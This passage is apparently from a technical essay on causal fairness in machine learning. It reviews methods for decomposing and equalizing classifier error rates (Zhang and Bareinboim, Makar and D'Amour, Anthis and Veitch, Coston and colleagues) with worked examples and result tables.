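Zhang and Bareinboim also use the three measures to train new classifiers. Their procedure first selects features, starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improves prediction while keeping the explanation criterion satisfied. After each addition, it drops any earlier feature whose removal would improve the result. Using the selected features, it then looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps the direct, indirect and spurious parts each within a chosen limit. This second step can be hard in general, but it becomes a standard optimization problem if all the features are discrete, or if the limits apply to a linear score that the classifier converts into yes-or-no predictions.

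The first experiment used simulated data from a model like the COMPAS graph, with an extra variable that all the others affect. The paper reports the following figures for the false positive rate:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 |
| Gap cut in half | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 |
| Each part cut in half | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 |

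A negative gap means that group 1 has the lower false positive rate. For the classifier in the last row, the paper also gives an indirect part of −0.194 and a spurious part of −0.236. These match the gap only if we treat them as already including the formula's minus signs and add them to the direct part, which gives 0.191 − 0.194 − 0.236 = −0.239. Subtracting them, as the formula does with the reversed measures, would give a gap of 0.621.

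On that reading, the indirect and spurious parts sum to about −0.86 both before and after the training procedure halved the gap, so the entire reduction came from a larger direct part. The paths through other features favored group 1, and the classifier offset them by responding more strongly to group membership itself. Zhang and Bareinboim conclude that reducing the gap does not necessarily reduce unfairness in the underlying causal process.

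The exact figures need caution because they do not follow from the equations in Zhang and Bareinboim's technical report. Under those equations, the two groups are equal in size and 82% of each group has Y = 0, so each group's Y = 0 members make up 41% of all people. A classifier with 90.4% accuracy misclassifies about 9.6% of people. Even if every mistake were a false positive in the same group, the gap would be 0.096/0.41, or about 0.23, half the reported size. The equations also make A and Z independent, even among people with the same outcome, so the spurious part should be zero. Either the experiment used other equations or the paper's results contain an error.

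The hospital example can show the same thing without relying on that experiment. Suppose the hospital closes its original gap of 0.30 by raising every healthy person's chance of being flagged by 0.20 in group 0 and lowering it by 0.10 in group 1. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 0.44. The direct part has gone from 0.10 to −0.20, which exactly offsets the indirect part of 0.16 and the spurious part of 0.04. Before the correction, a healthy person under 60 with a normal blood test had a 10% chance of being flagged in group 0 and a 20% chance in group 1. Those chances are now 30% and 10%.

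### The experiment on the COMPAS data

The second experiment used ProPublica's records of black and white defendants. Zhang and Bareinboim trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending, so the results are not about the COMPAS scores. They aimed to keep the direct part between −0.01 and 0.01.

| Inputs | Constraint | Accuracy | Gap | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, background, convictions | None | 74.6% | −0.077 | Not estimated |
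| Race, background, convictions | Gap | 73.7% | −0.005 | Not estimated |
| Race, background | None | Not stated | Not stated | −0.066 |
| Race, background | Gap | Not stated | Not stated | 0.015 |
| Race, background | Direct part | 72.1% | Not stated | −0.001 |

The classifiers that use convictions do not meet the explanation criterion, so Zhang and Bareinboim did not estimate their direct parts. They trained the remaining classifiers without convictions as an input, which makes the criterion easy to satisfy. They describe the direct parts of −0.066 and 0.015 as significant, but 0.015 is only slightly above their limit, and they give no margin of error.

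Removing convictions and limiting the direct part together reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 72.1%. At least some of that loss was avoidable, because the direct part for white defendants can be computed with convictions among the inputs, as the earlier calculation shows. Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem also implies that a classifier without race as an input has a direct part of zero, whatever else it uses, but they do not report how accurate such a classifier would be.

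The signs of the gaps are also puzzling. The technical report codes white defendants as 0 and black defendants as 1, and the paper defines the gap as the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0. A gap of −0.077 would therefore mean that black defendants had the lower false positive rate, whereas ProPublica found that their rate under COMPAS was 21 percentage points higher. The new classifiers could differ from COMPAS, or the labels in the experiment could be the reverse of those in the report, and neither version of the paper makes clear which. The sizes of the gaps still show how much difference each constraint made, but the signs are not a reliable guide to which group the classifiers disadvantage.

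### The reviewers' objections

In their published reviews, the three reviewers of Zhang and Bareinboim's paper questioned the form and purpose of the decomposition. One considered the formula technically correct but unintuitive, because it subtracts effects of a reversed change where a reader would expect it to add effects of the same change. Most of this objection goes away in the table for the hospital example, where the parts add up if we define each one as the increase from one row to the next.

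The reversed terms are needed because the later changes start after earlier ones have already happened. In the original hospital example, the indirect error rate is 0.16 in one direction and −0.16 in the other, so reversing the direction only changes the sign. With the added term 0.1AW, it is 0.16 forward and −0.20 in reverse, and only the reversed figure gives the correct total. A formula of the same form is still used for differences in outcomes, without conditioning on Y. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies it to a data set on gender and income. In these data, women are about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and the paper attributes about 16 of those points to the direct path, given its causal assumptions.

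Zhang and Bareinboim's experiments show that the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap can offset one another. This is a reason to limit each part separately, instead of limiting the gap, only if we object to some paths more than others, and the paper does not say which paths are unfair. Its first experiment cuts all three parts in half, which is hard to justify as a goal because it leaves half of any unfair effect in place and reduces acceptable effects for no reason.

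The later *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives a better answer, based on the legal idea of business necessity, under which an employer or lender may sometimes use information associated with race or sex because it is relevant to the job or the loan. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this idea into a rule. People first decide which of the direct, indirect and spurious paths business necessity covers, and the parts for all the other paths must be zero. If it covers none of them, all three parts must be zero, a condition that *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still uses. These papers work with differences in predictions that do not condition on the true outcome, but the same reasoning applies to error rates. The hospital might justify its use of the blood test, which would allow the indirect part of 0.16, but still have to remove the direct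 part of 0.10.

Sources disagree about which paths are acceptable. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, interprets any nonzero part as unfair. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* argues that even a spurious part can be unfair when it comes from an algorithm, because the algorithm may infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against black defendants. The three-way division can also be too coarse, because an indirect effect combines every mediator. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) makes this point about related measures that do not condition on Y. In its hiring example, gender affects both education and hobbies. An employer might justify relying on education but not on hobbies, and a single indirect figure does not separate them.

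The reviewer who raised the purpose of the limits was also concerned about testing. A constrained classifier is in effect trained for a world in which the constraints hold, but Zhang and Bareinboim measure its accuracy on data from the existing world. That seems the right test for a court or bank that will use the classifier on the existing population.

The measures condition on the true outcome, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) identifies as the feature that sets them apart from the other causal criteria it discusses. One reason to do so is that the error-rate gap compares people with the same outcome, so a measure that ignores the outcome cannot be split into parts that add up to the gap. The technical report gives a second reason. It proves that the usual direct effect, which averages over the whole population, is a weighted average of the direct error rates for each combination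 of group and outcome, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a classifier's direct use of group membership raises the chance of a flag by 10 percentage points for healthy people and lowers it by 10 points for an equal number of sick people. The direct effect averages to zero, even though it causes more false alarms among healthy people and more missed diagnoses among sick people.

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the difference with a simulation of people with a positive outcome. They trained one classifier with limits of 0.01 and 0.05 on the direct and indirect error rates, and another with the same limits on the corresponding averages over everyone. The second classifier's indirect error rate was 0.07, above the 0.05 limit that the first one met. A third classifier had a limit on the counterfactual fairness measure, which combines all the causal paths from A to the prediction. Its direct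 part was −0.102 and its indirect part was 0.096, so they almost cancelled.

This answer justifies conditioning on Y only for someone who already wants to explain unequal error rates. It gives no reason to trust Y when the record is biased. The reviewer added that the calculations are valid only if there are no unrecorded common causes, and that they rely on assumptions about counterfactuals that no experiment can test.

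## When equal error rates amount to counterfactual fairness

Zhang and Bareinboim's formula explains an error-rate gap after someone has measured it. Other researchers have looked for causal models in which the gap itself shows whether a classifier is counterfactually fair. Such models would be useful because anyone with the records can compute error rates, but the score a defendant would have received as a member of another race is unobservable. These researchers think the right group criterion to check depends on how the data were generated.

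The clearest case is anti-causal prediction, in which a classifier predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from a scan. If the disease (Y) affects a feature of the scan, and that feature is related to A only through Y, then the feature carries no information about A among people with the same disease status. Any score built from it therefore satisfies separation. The financial record X2 in Scenario I was such a feature. Predicting an effect from its causes does not guarantee separation. The classifier that flagged young people used a cause of rearrest that group membership did not affect, and its error rates still differed between the groups.

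### Detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study a network that detects pneumonia (Y) in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as A. Their graph has these arrows:

- Y → X* → X
- A → X
- A ↔ Y

X is the image, and X* is the part of its content that pneumonia (Y) affects. Sex affects other parts of the image. Neither sex nor pneumonia causes the other, but they may be associated because of where the data came from. The only open path between sex and X* runs through Y, so conditioning on Y blocks it, and a score based on X* alone satisfies separation. But if pneumonia is more common in one sex, a network can predict it better in the training data by also detecting sex from the image.

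Makar and D'Amour give a reason to avoid this shortcut even if accuracy is all that matters. They consider a family of populations that differ only in the sex ratio among sick and healthy patients. The share of people with pneumonia is the same in each population, and so is the way images look for patients of a given sex and disease status. A predictor is risk-invariant if its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is the same in every such population.

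Separation guarantees risk invariance in this graph. Within each disease status, the average loss is a weighted average of the losses for men and women. Separation makes those two losses equal, so changing the weights doesn't change the average. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best risk-invariant predictor is the probability of pneumonia given X*, which satisfies separation. This predictor fails demographic parity whenever pneumonia is more common in one sex.

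They tested this on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, from which they kept 21,232 studies showing either definite pneumonia or no abnormality. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Overall, 30% had pneumonia, so 79% of the women in the training data were sick, compared with under 5% of the men.

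They then trained four networks, three with a penalty for representing men's and women's images differently. In each of the six test sets, women's share of the pneumonia patients equaled men's share of the healthy patients, and this share ranged from 10% to 95% across the sets.

| What the penalty encouraged | Result |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Best on data like the training data, but performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed |
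| Independence from sex overall (demographic parity) | The network used sex in the opposite direction |
| Independence from sex within each disease status (separation) | Some reliance on sex remained |
| Independence from sex after reweighting patients so that sex and pneumonia are unrelated | Least reliance on sex, and a smaller error-rate gap than the network trained directly for separation |

Training directly for separation did worse than reweighting because it had to compare men and women within each disease status, using batches of only 64 images. An average batch would have included about two men with pneumonia. The reweighted comparison uses all 64 images together and counts each man with pneumonia 6.6 times.

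The experiment supports the theory under favorable conditions. The researchers created the association between sex and pneumonia by removing records, so the test populations differed in exactly the way the theory assumes. Two real hospitals might also differ in their equipment or the severity of their cases. Makar and D'Amour also mention a task that does not fit their assumptions. Heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so age and disease interact in producing the signal.

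### From robust predictions to counterfactual fairness

Makar and D'Amour deliberately avoid asking what a patient's X-ray would have looked like had the patient been of the other sex. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), a study of text classifiers, links equal error rates to such questions. It calls a predictor counterfactually invariant if its prediction would stay the same were something that should not matter, such as a film's genre, different. When that something is race or sex, counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness.

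A counterfactually invariant predictor can depend only on the part of the features that A does not affect. Veitch and colleagues use causal graphs to work out how that part must be related to A in the data:

- If Y causes the features, the predictor satisfies separation.
- If the features cause Y, and A and Y may share an unrecorded cause but did not influence who entered the data, it satisfies demographic parity.
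- If the features cause Y, and A and Y are associated only because both influenced who entered the data, it satisfies separation, provided that the features A affects add nothing to the prediction of Y.

They suggest in a remark that counterfactual fairness could be the fundamental criterion, and that the causal graph would then determine whether to enforce demographic parity or equalized odds. They leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

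The theorem shows that invariance implies the group criterion, but Veitch and colleagues say that the criterion does not guarantee invariance. They therefore tested whether enforcing it helps in practice. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews to carry an artificial signal associated with the review's score. They trained classifiers to predict the score, then reversed the signal in each review and counted how many predictions changed. The score causes the text here, so the theory recommends separation. A penalty based on separation reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result using demographic parity.

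They also trained classifiers to detect whether a real review was about clothing, and tested them by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The separation penalty made the classifiers less sensitive to the swaps, and the demographic parity penalty made them more sensitive. Enforcing the criterion that fits the graph can therefore bring a classifier closer to invariance, at least for text, where researchers can test invariance by editing the input. They can't run the same test for a defendant's race, because they can't change it and observe the life that would have followed.

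### Three ways to bias a data set

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, go further and claim equivalence. Under the right graph, they argue, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies a particular group criterion. They write X_A^⊥ for the part of the features that A does not affect, and make three assumptions:

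- The association between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that Y is independent of X given X_A^⊥ and A. Once we know a person's group and X_A^⊥, the other features do not help us predict Y.
- Nothing in the model causes A, so A shares no common cause with the features or with Y.
- Faithfulness holds among A, Y and the prediction.

These assumptions exclude the COMPAS graph. There, race affects convictions, which help predict reoffending, and race shares an unrecorded cause with age.

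Their Theorem 2 states when counterfactual fairness is equivalent to each of three criteria. They apply calibration to yes-or-no predictions as well as to scores.

- Demographic parity: no open path connects X_A^⊥ and A.
- Equalized odds: every open path between X_A^⊥ and A contains Y, and every blocked path has something other than Y blocking it.
- Calibration: every open path between Y and A contains X_A^⊥, and every blocked path has something other than X_A^⊥ blocking it.

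Anthis and Veitch apply the theorem to three common sources of bias. In the table, S stands for a person's inclusion in the data, and the line without an arrowhead means that either variable may cause the other.

| Source of bias | Relevant path | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | X_A^⊥ → actual crime → Y ← A | Race affects whether a crime leads to prosecution, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
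| Selection on label | X_A^⊥ — Y → S ← A | Disease and wealth both affect who has a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | Y ← X_A^⊥ → S ← A | A bank has data only on its own customers, and finances and group membership both affect who becomes one | Calibration |

### Selection on label, step by step

In the lab-test example, doctors use test results to predict a disease (Y). Sick people and wealthy people are both more likely to have the test. The data include only people who were tested, so any analysis of the data conditions on being tested (S), which is a collider. This opens a path between wealth and disease that continues to the test result.

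Because the path is open, test results and wealth are associated in the data, and a fair classifier can fail demographic parity. But Y is a non-collider on the path, so conditioning on Y blocks it. Among patients with the same disease status, the test result is unrelated to wealth, so a classifier based only on the result satisfies equalized odds.

In an invented example of this pattern, there are 1,000 wealthy and 1,000 poor people, with 200 sick people in each group. Among the wealthy, 80% of sick people and 40% of healthy people take the test, compared with 60% and 10% among the poor. Of those who take it, 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people get an abnormal result, whatever their wealth. The classifier flags everyone with an abnormal result.

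| Among people tested | Wealthy | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 160 | 120 |
| Healthy | 320 | 80 |
| Flagged | 160 of 480 (33%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 80% | 92% |

Wealth has no effect on anyone's test result, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. An auditor who checked demographic parity or predictive parity would wrongly conclude that it is not. If everyone had the test, the classifier would flag 24% of each group and satisfy all three criteria.

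The converse depends on faithfulness. Suppose the classifier also uses the patient's address, which wealth affects. The path from wealth through address to the prediction does not contain Y, so it stays open when we condition on Y. Under faithfulness, an open path produces an association, so the error rates must differ. A classifier with equal error rates therefore cannot use the address or anything else that wealth affects.

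With measurement error, Y itself is the collider. A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, but conditioning on Y creates a gap in its error rates, as it did for the classifier that flagged young people. If race affects only how the police and courts record crime, we should therefore expect a fair risk score to have unequal error rates. If race affects both the recording of Y and inclusion in the data, none of the three equivalences holds under the path conditions.

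The equivalence with calibration needs a qualification that Anthis and Veitch do not give. Suppose that in both groups, applicants with average finances repay 60% of the time and those with strong finances 90%. The bank's customers from one group mostly have average finances, and those from the other mostly have strong finances. A classifier that approves both types uses nothing that group membership affects, but its approved customers repay at about 60% in one group and 90% in the other. A score equal to the probability of repayment given the applicant's finances avoids this problem.

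### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch also question whether counterfactual fairness has to reduce accuracy. Studies of that trade-off usually measure accuracy on data like the training data, which may contain the bias that the fairness criterion is meant to address. Their Theorem 1 concerns accuracy in a target population without selection effects. It states that the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest loss on the biased data also has the lowest loss of any predictor in the target population, in either of two cases:

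- The association between A and Y comes from selection on predictors.
- The association comes from selection on label, and Y is equally common in the biased data and the target population.

For selection on label, the proof uses Bayes' theorem. Selection depends only on A and Y, so it does not change the distribution of X_A^⊥ among people with a given outcome. If Y is also equally common in both populations, a given value of X_A^⊥ implies the same probability of Y in both. Group membership adds no further information about Y in the target population, so leaving it out does not make the predictions worse.

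The condition on Y is hard to meet, and the lab-test example does not meet it. Sick people are more likely to have the test, so in the invented numbers the disease affects 41% of people tested but only 20% of the population. A person with an abnormal result has an 85% chance of being sick in the data but only a 67% chance in the population. Someone who knows the population rate can correct the predictions, but the theorem does not guarantee accuracy without that correction.

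Anthis and Veitch tested their results on Adult, a standard data set for predicting income. They randomly assigned each person a simulated protected attribute, A, and, for people with A = 1, changed the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8, so that A affected the features. They then made three biased versions of this target population and trained predictors on each.

The naive predictor uses A and all the features. To build the counterfactually fair predictor, they ran the naive one twice for each person, once with A = 1 and once with A = 0, and averaged the two results, weighting each by that group's share of the target population. They prove (Theorem 3) that this average is counterfactually fair if the association between A and Y is purely spurious.

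| Source of bias | Target accuracy, naive | Target accuracy, counterfactually fair | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Calibration difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.8031 | 0.8204 | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on label | 0.8566 | 0.8663 | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.8700 | 0.8699 | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

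The last three columns describe the counterfactually fair predictor. In each row, the criterion that the theory predicts is the one closest to zero. Under selection on label, the naive predictor was more accurate on the biased data (0.8771 against 0.8610), but the fair one was more accurate in the target population, where it matched a model trained on that population (0.8655).

Little of the gain in accuracy comes from the averaging, since a predictor trained without A already reached 0.8652 in the target population. Leaving out A therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the naive predictor. The experiment tests only one direction of the claimed equivalence. Anthis and Veitch built a counterfactually fair predictor and confirmed that it satisfied the expected criterion. They did not enforce the criterion and then check whether the result was counterfactually fair, although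 they recommend that procedure to practitioners.

### Whether enforcing equal error rates is enough

The procedure can fail because a classifier can equalize error rates without removing A's influence. Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds can do this by making A's effects cancel out. The faithfulness assumption excludes such cancellation, so the equivalence does not cover classifiers that satisfy equalized odds in this way.

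An extreme example is Loftus and colleagues' rule, which predicts A for half the population and 1 − A for the rest. If the split is random, the rule flags half of each group whatever the true outcome, so it satisfies equalized odds even though changing anyone's group would reverse their prediction.

The corrected score in Scenario II shows that a more realistic rule can also fail counterfactual fairness. Approving applicants whose wealth minus A is above zero sets a separate wealth threshold for each group and equalizes their error rates. But group membership affects wealth, and the equations imply that the rule approves 24% of group −1 and 76% of group 1. No common cause links group and wealth, so if the members of group −1 had belonged to group 1, the rule would have approved 76% of them. More than half would have received a different decision, which an auditor who looked only at the error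 rates would miss. This does not contradict the theorem, because Scenario II is not purely spurious.

Training penalties can also produce cancellation. Pneumonia was far more common among the women in Makar and D'Amour's training data, so a network that detected pneumonia and ignored sex would have flagged more women. Their network with the demographic parity penalty reduced this difference by using sex to push its predictions the other way.

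Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, consider a yes-or-no variable that depends only on A and random background factors. Even if the variable is independent of A, the share of people whose value would be the same in either group could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the variable takes each value. They prove that, in general, no set of independences in the data guarantees a minimum for this share.

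They also address the usual defense of faithfulness, which is that exact cancellation almost never happens in a model chosen at random. They show by similar reasoning that almost none of the discrete models that already satisfy the relevant independences are counterfactually invariant. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of models. For a classifier trained to have equal error rates, the relevant set is the models that already satisfy the independences, since faithfulness, as Kilbertus and colleagues argued, tends to fail when people design predictors.

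Fawkes and Evans identify another practical limit. In almost all discrete models, a counterfactually fair predictor can use only variables that A does not affect. If A affects every recorded feature, as some researchers believe race does, the only counterfactually fair predictor gives everyone the same prediction. That predictor has equal error rates, but so do many others that are not counterfactually fair.

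### Silva's warning about equivalence

A similar dispute arose over demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that "blanket statements of equivalence" between causal and purely statistical concepts require caution.

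The trivial modification is to declare that a prediction satisfying demographic parity is the person's unobserved background factor. By definition, changing A does not change a background factor, so it does not change the prediction either. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they are free to choose the causal model. Their proof therefore shows that the predictor is fair in a model built for the purpose. Silva objects that calling a quantity a background factor does not make it one in the world that produced the data.

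Silva's counterexample is a score that measures how far a person's feature value is above or below their group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's own algorithms rescales scores in much the same way. If the feature is normally distributed in each group, the score has the same distribution in both, so it satisfies demographic parity. The score is counterfactually fair only if each person would have the same relative position in either group. The data cannot show whether this is true, because each person belongs to only one group.

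The same argument applies to error rates. Suppose poverty raises a blood marker used to diagnose a disease. In the wealthy group, the marker averages 0 for healthy people and 2 for sick people. In the poor group, it averages 1 and 3. All four distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier flags wealthy people above 1 and poor people above 2, its false positive and false negative rates are 15.9% in both groups.

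If poverty adds exactly 1 to everyone's marker, the two thresholds undo its effect, and the classifier is counterfactually fair. But poverty might raise the marker a lot in some people and lower it in others. If the values a person would have when wealthy and when poor have a correlation of 0.5 among people with the same disease status, about 19% of people would get a different result if they were in the other group. The recorded data would be the same in both cases. Even an experiment that assigned people to wealth or poverty at random could not distinguish the two cases, because we would still observe only one of the two values for each person.

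Low error rates limit how often this can happen. In this example, a person whose result would change with their group would be misclassified in one group or the other, so this could affect at most 15.9% + 15.9%, or about 32%, of people.

The claim that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity also requires causal assumptions. Bhadane and colleagues prove it for the Berkeley admissions example, assuming that no unrecorded factor affects more than one of the variables. Under that assumption, unequal admission rates could show that admissions were not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions under which the implication holds. The lab-test classifier does not meet those conditions. It is counterfactually fair, but because of selection it flags 33% of the wealthy people tested and 52% of the poor.

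If an auditor has good reason to believe that the data are anti-causal or come from selection on label, and that the other assumptions about the graph hold, unequal error rates show that the classifier is not counterfactually fair. Equal error rates are good evidence of counterfactual fairness only if they did not result from cancellation, which the auditor must check by examining how the classifier was built.

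### Stability when the mix of groups changes

Equalized odds also has a consequence that does not depend on counterfactuals. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, ask how a classifier's overall true and false positive rates change when the share of each group changes among people with the same outcome. They hold fixed how common each outcome is and how features are distributed within each combination of group and outcome. Writing π for group 1's share of the people with outcome y, the overall rate of positive predictions among those people is

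P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) + π[P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y)]

The expression in square brackets is the error-rate gap. If it is zero for both outcomes, changing the mix of groups has no effect on either rate. If it is not zero, the rate changes linearly as π goes from 0 to 1, and the largest possible change equals the gap. A classifier therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly when its overall true and false positive rates do not depend on the mix of groups.

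In ProPublica's data, black defendants make up 55% of those with no new arrest, and the overall false positive rate is 35%. If each group's own rate stayed the same but the black share were 10%, as it might be in another county, the overall rate would be about 26%. Depending on the mix, the overall rate could range from 23% to 45%.

Makar and D'Amour's proof of risk invariance uses the same weighted average, and their graph gives a reason to expect its components to stay fixed. Pneumonia affects a lung in the same way whatever the sex ratio of a hospital's patients. Taturyan and colleagues simply assume this, which is less plausible for rearrest. A county with a different racial mix may also have different policing, which could change who is rearrested and therefore the false positive rate within each group.

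## Measuring errors against what would have happened without intervention

All of these results measure errors against the recorded outcome, Y, which can mislead when people act on the predictions. Suppose a school tutors students a model predicts will fail, and some of them pass as a result. An auditor who compares the predictions with the records will count those students as false positives, even though they would have failed without tutoring.

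Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) argue in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that the auditor should measure errors against Y^0, the outcome a person would have if nobody intervened. The recorded outcome Y equals Y^0 for people who did not receive the intervention and Y^1, the outcome with the intervention, for those who did. Coston and colleagues call the criterion discussed so far, which conditions on Y, observational equalized odds. Their alternative, counterfactual equalized odds, requires the score R to be independent of A given Y^0.

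An invented example shows how much error rates measured against observed outcomes can differ from those measured against what would have happened without help. Each of two groups has 1,000 people, 400 of whom would come to harm without help. In each group, a tool flags 80% of those 400 and 20% of the other 600. In group 1, help prevents harm for half of the 400, at the same rate among flagged and unflagged people. Nobody in group 0 gets help.

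| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Came to harm | 200 | 400 |
| Did not come to harm | 800 | 600 |
| Flagged, among those who did not come to harm | 280 | 120 |
| Observed false positive rate | 35% | 20% |
| False positive rate against Y^0 | 20% | 20% |

The extra 160 flags in group 1 belong to people who avoided the outcome because they received help. The false negative rate is 20% in both groups on either measure, so the tool satisfies the counterfactual criterion and fails the observational one. Closing the observed gap in false positives by withdrawing flags in group 1 at random would mean removing three in seven of that group's flags. The tool would then miss 54% of the people in group 1 who need help, up from 20%.

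Counterfactual fairness changes the protected attribute instead of the decision, which Coston and colleagues think would give the wrong answer in cases like theirs. They imagine a girl who is likely to fail because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. The school may conclude that she doesn't need a tutor if it considers how she would have done as a boy, but it will give her one if it considers how she will do without a tutor.

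### Estimating an outcome that nobody recorded

Nobody can observe Y^0 for a person who received the intervention, so an analyst has to estimate it. Coston and colleagues train a risk model only on cases in which no one intervened. The usual approach trains on all cases, so it predicts what will happen if people keep making the decisions they made in the past. It underestimates the risk to people whom past interventions tended to help.

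Checking a tool's error rates is harder, because the cases without intervention are not typical. Child welfare workers, for instance, are more likely to investigate when the suspected abuser has a history of abuse. Coston and colleagues therefore use a doubly robust estimator, which combines two models. One predicts each person's outcome without the intervention, and the other predicts their chance of not receiving it. The estimator starts with the first model's prediction for everyone. For people who received no intervention, it adds the error in that prediction, divided by their chance of not receiving the intervention. Dividing by this chance gives extra weight to people who resemble those who usually receive the intervention.

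Suppose the first model gives a family a 30% risk, the second gives it a 25% chance of no investigation, nobody investigates, and harm follows. The family's value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.25, or 3.1. An investigated family with the same predictions gets 0.3. A single family's probability can't be 3.1, but the average value over many families estimates the share with Y^0 = 1. The total for flagged families divided by the total for all families estimates the tool's true positive rate against Y^0. The method is "doubly robust" because, in large samples, the estimate is accurate if either model is right.

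Measuring errors this way also requires assumptions about how people made the earlier decisions. Everyone must have had some chance of receiving no intervention, and one person's intervention must not change another person's outcome. The records must also include everything that influenced both the decision and Y^0. This last assumption, known as no unmeasured confounding, is impossible to test with the same data. If judges detain defendants because of unrecorded remarks that also predict reoffending, the estimates will be wrong.

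Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral to the hotline within six months. The usual model did better than the one trained to predict Y^0 when both were judged by recorded outcomes. The doubly robust estimates reversed the ranking and indicated that the usual model underestimated risk for both Black and white families. The recorded outcomes also made the model of Y^0 look badly calibrated by race. They explain that workers were more likely to investigate Black families, and that investigation reduced the risk.

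Since the doubly robust estimates depend on the assumptions, Coston and colleagues also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. If each model selected half of all calls for investigation, about the share actually investigated, the model of Y^0 would include 73% of the cases in which workers later removed the child from the home, and the usual model would include just over half. This is good evidence for the model of Y^0 if social workers judge risk well.

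### Equalizing the wrong error rates

Coston and colleagues prove that a classifier with equal observed error rates also has equal error rates against Y^0 only if a balance condition holds. The condition holds if the groups have the same rates of harm with and without the intervention, are equally likely to receive it and are flagged at the same rate, and if some further independences hold. Otherwise, several differences between the groups would have to cancel exactly, which Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect.

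Coston and colleagues use a simulation of 100,000 people to show what can go wrong. The two groups have the same risk without intervention, and the intervention cuts everyone's risk by 90%, but it reaches 71% of group 1 and only 40% of group 0. They took a model that predicts Y^0 and applied an extended version of the correction by Hardt and colleagues to equalize its observed error rates. The rates below use scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. The false positive rate is the average score among people without the outcome, and the false negative rate is the average shortfall from 1 among people with it.

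| | Group 1, before | Group 0, before | Group 1, after | Group 0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed false positive rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Observed false negative rate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate against Y^0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| False negative rate against Y^0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The correction closed a 2-point gap in observed error rates but opened a 6-point gap in error rates measured against Y^0, the outcome without intervention. Group 0 had received less help in the past, and the corrected scores understate its need for help more than they understate group 1's. Coston and colleagues did not repeat the test on the hotline data, where error rates were already similar across races.

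*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives a tutoring example in which a tool with equal observed error rates leaves a minority worse off than having no tool. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. Tutors already reach 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. In both groups, the tool has an observed false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. It predicts recorded outcomes well enough that, once we know a student's recorded outcome, also knowing their outcome without a tutor (Y^0) wouldn't help us predict whether the tool flags them.

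If tutoring always works, students who needed a tutor and got one look in the data like students who never needed one, and the tool flags only 10% of them. Among minority students in need, tutors reached 60% and missed 40%. The tool flags 10% of those reached and 80% of those missed, which is 38% of all minority students in need. The same calculation gives 52% for the majority. If a district assigned tutors strictly by the tool, the share of students in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to 38% in the minority and rise from 40% to 52% in the majority.

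### Adjusting an existing tool

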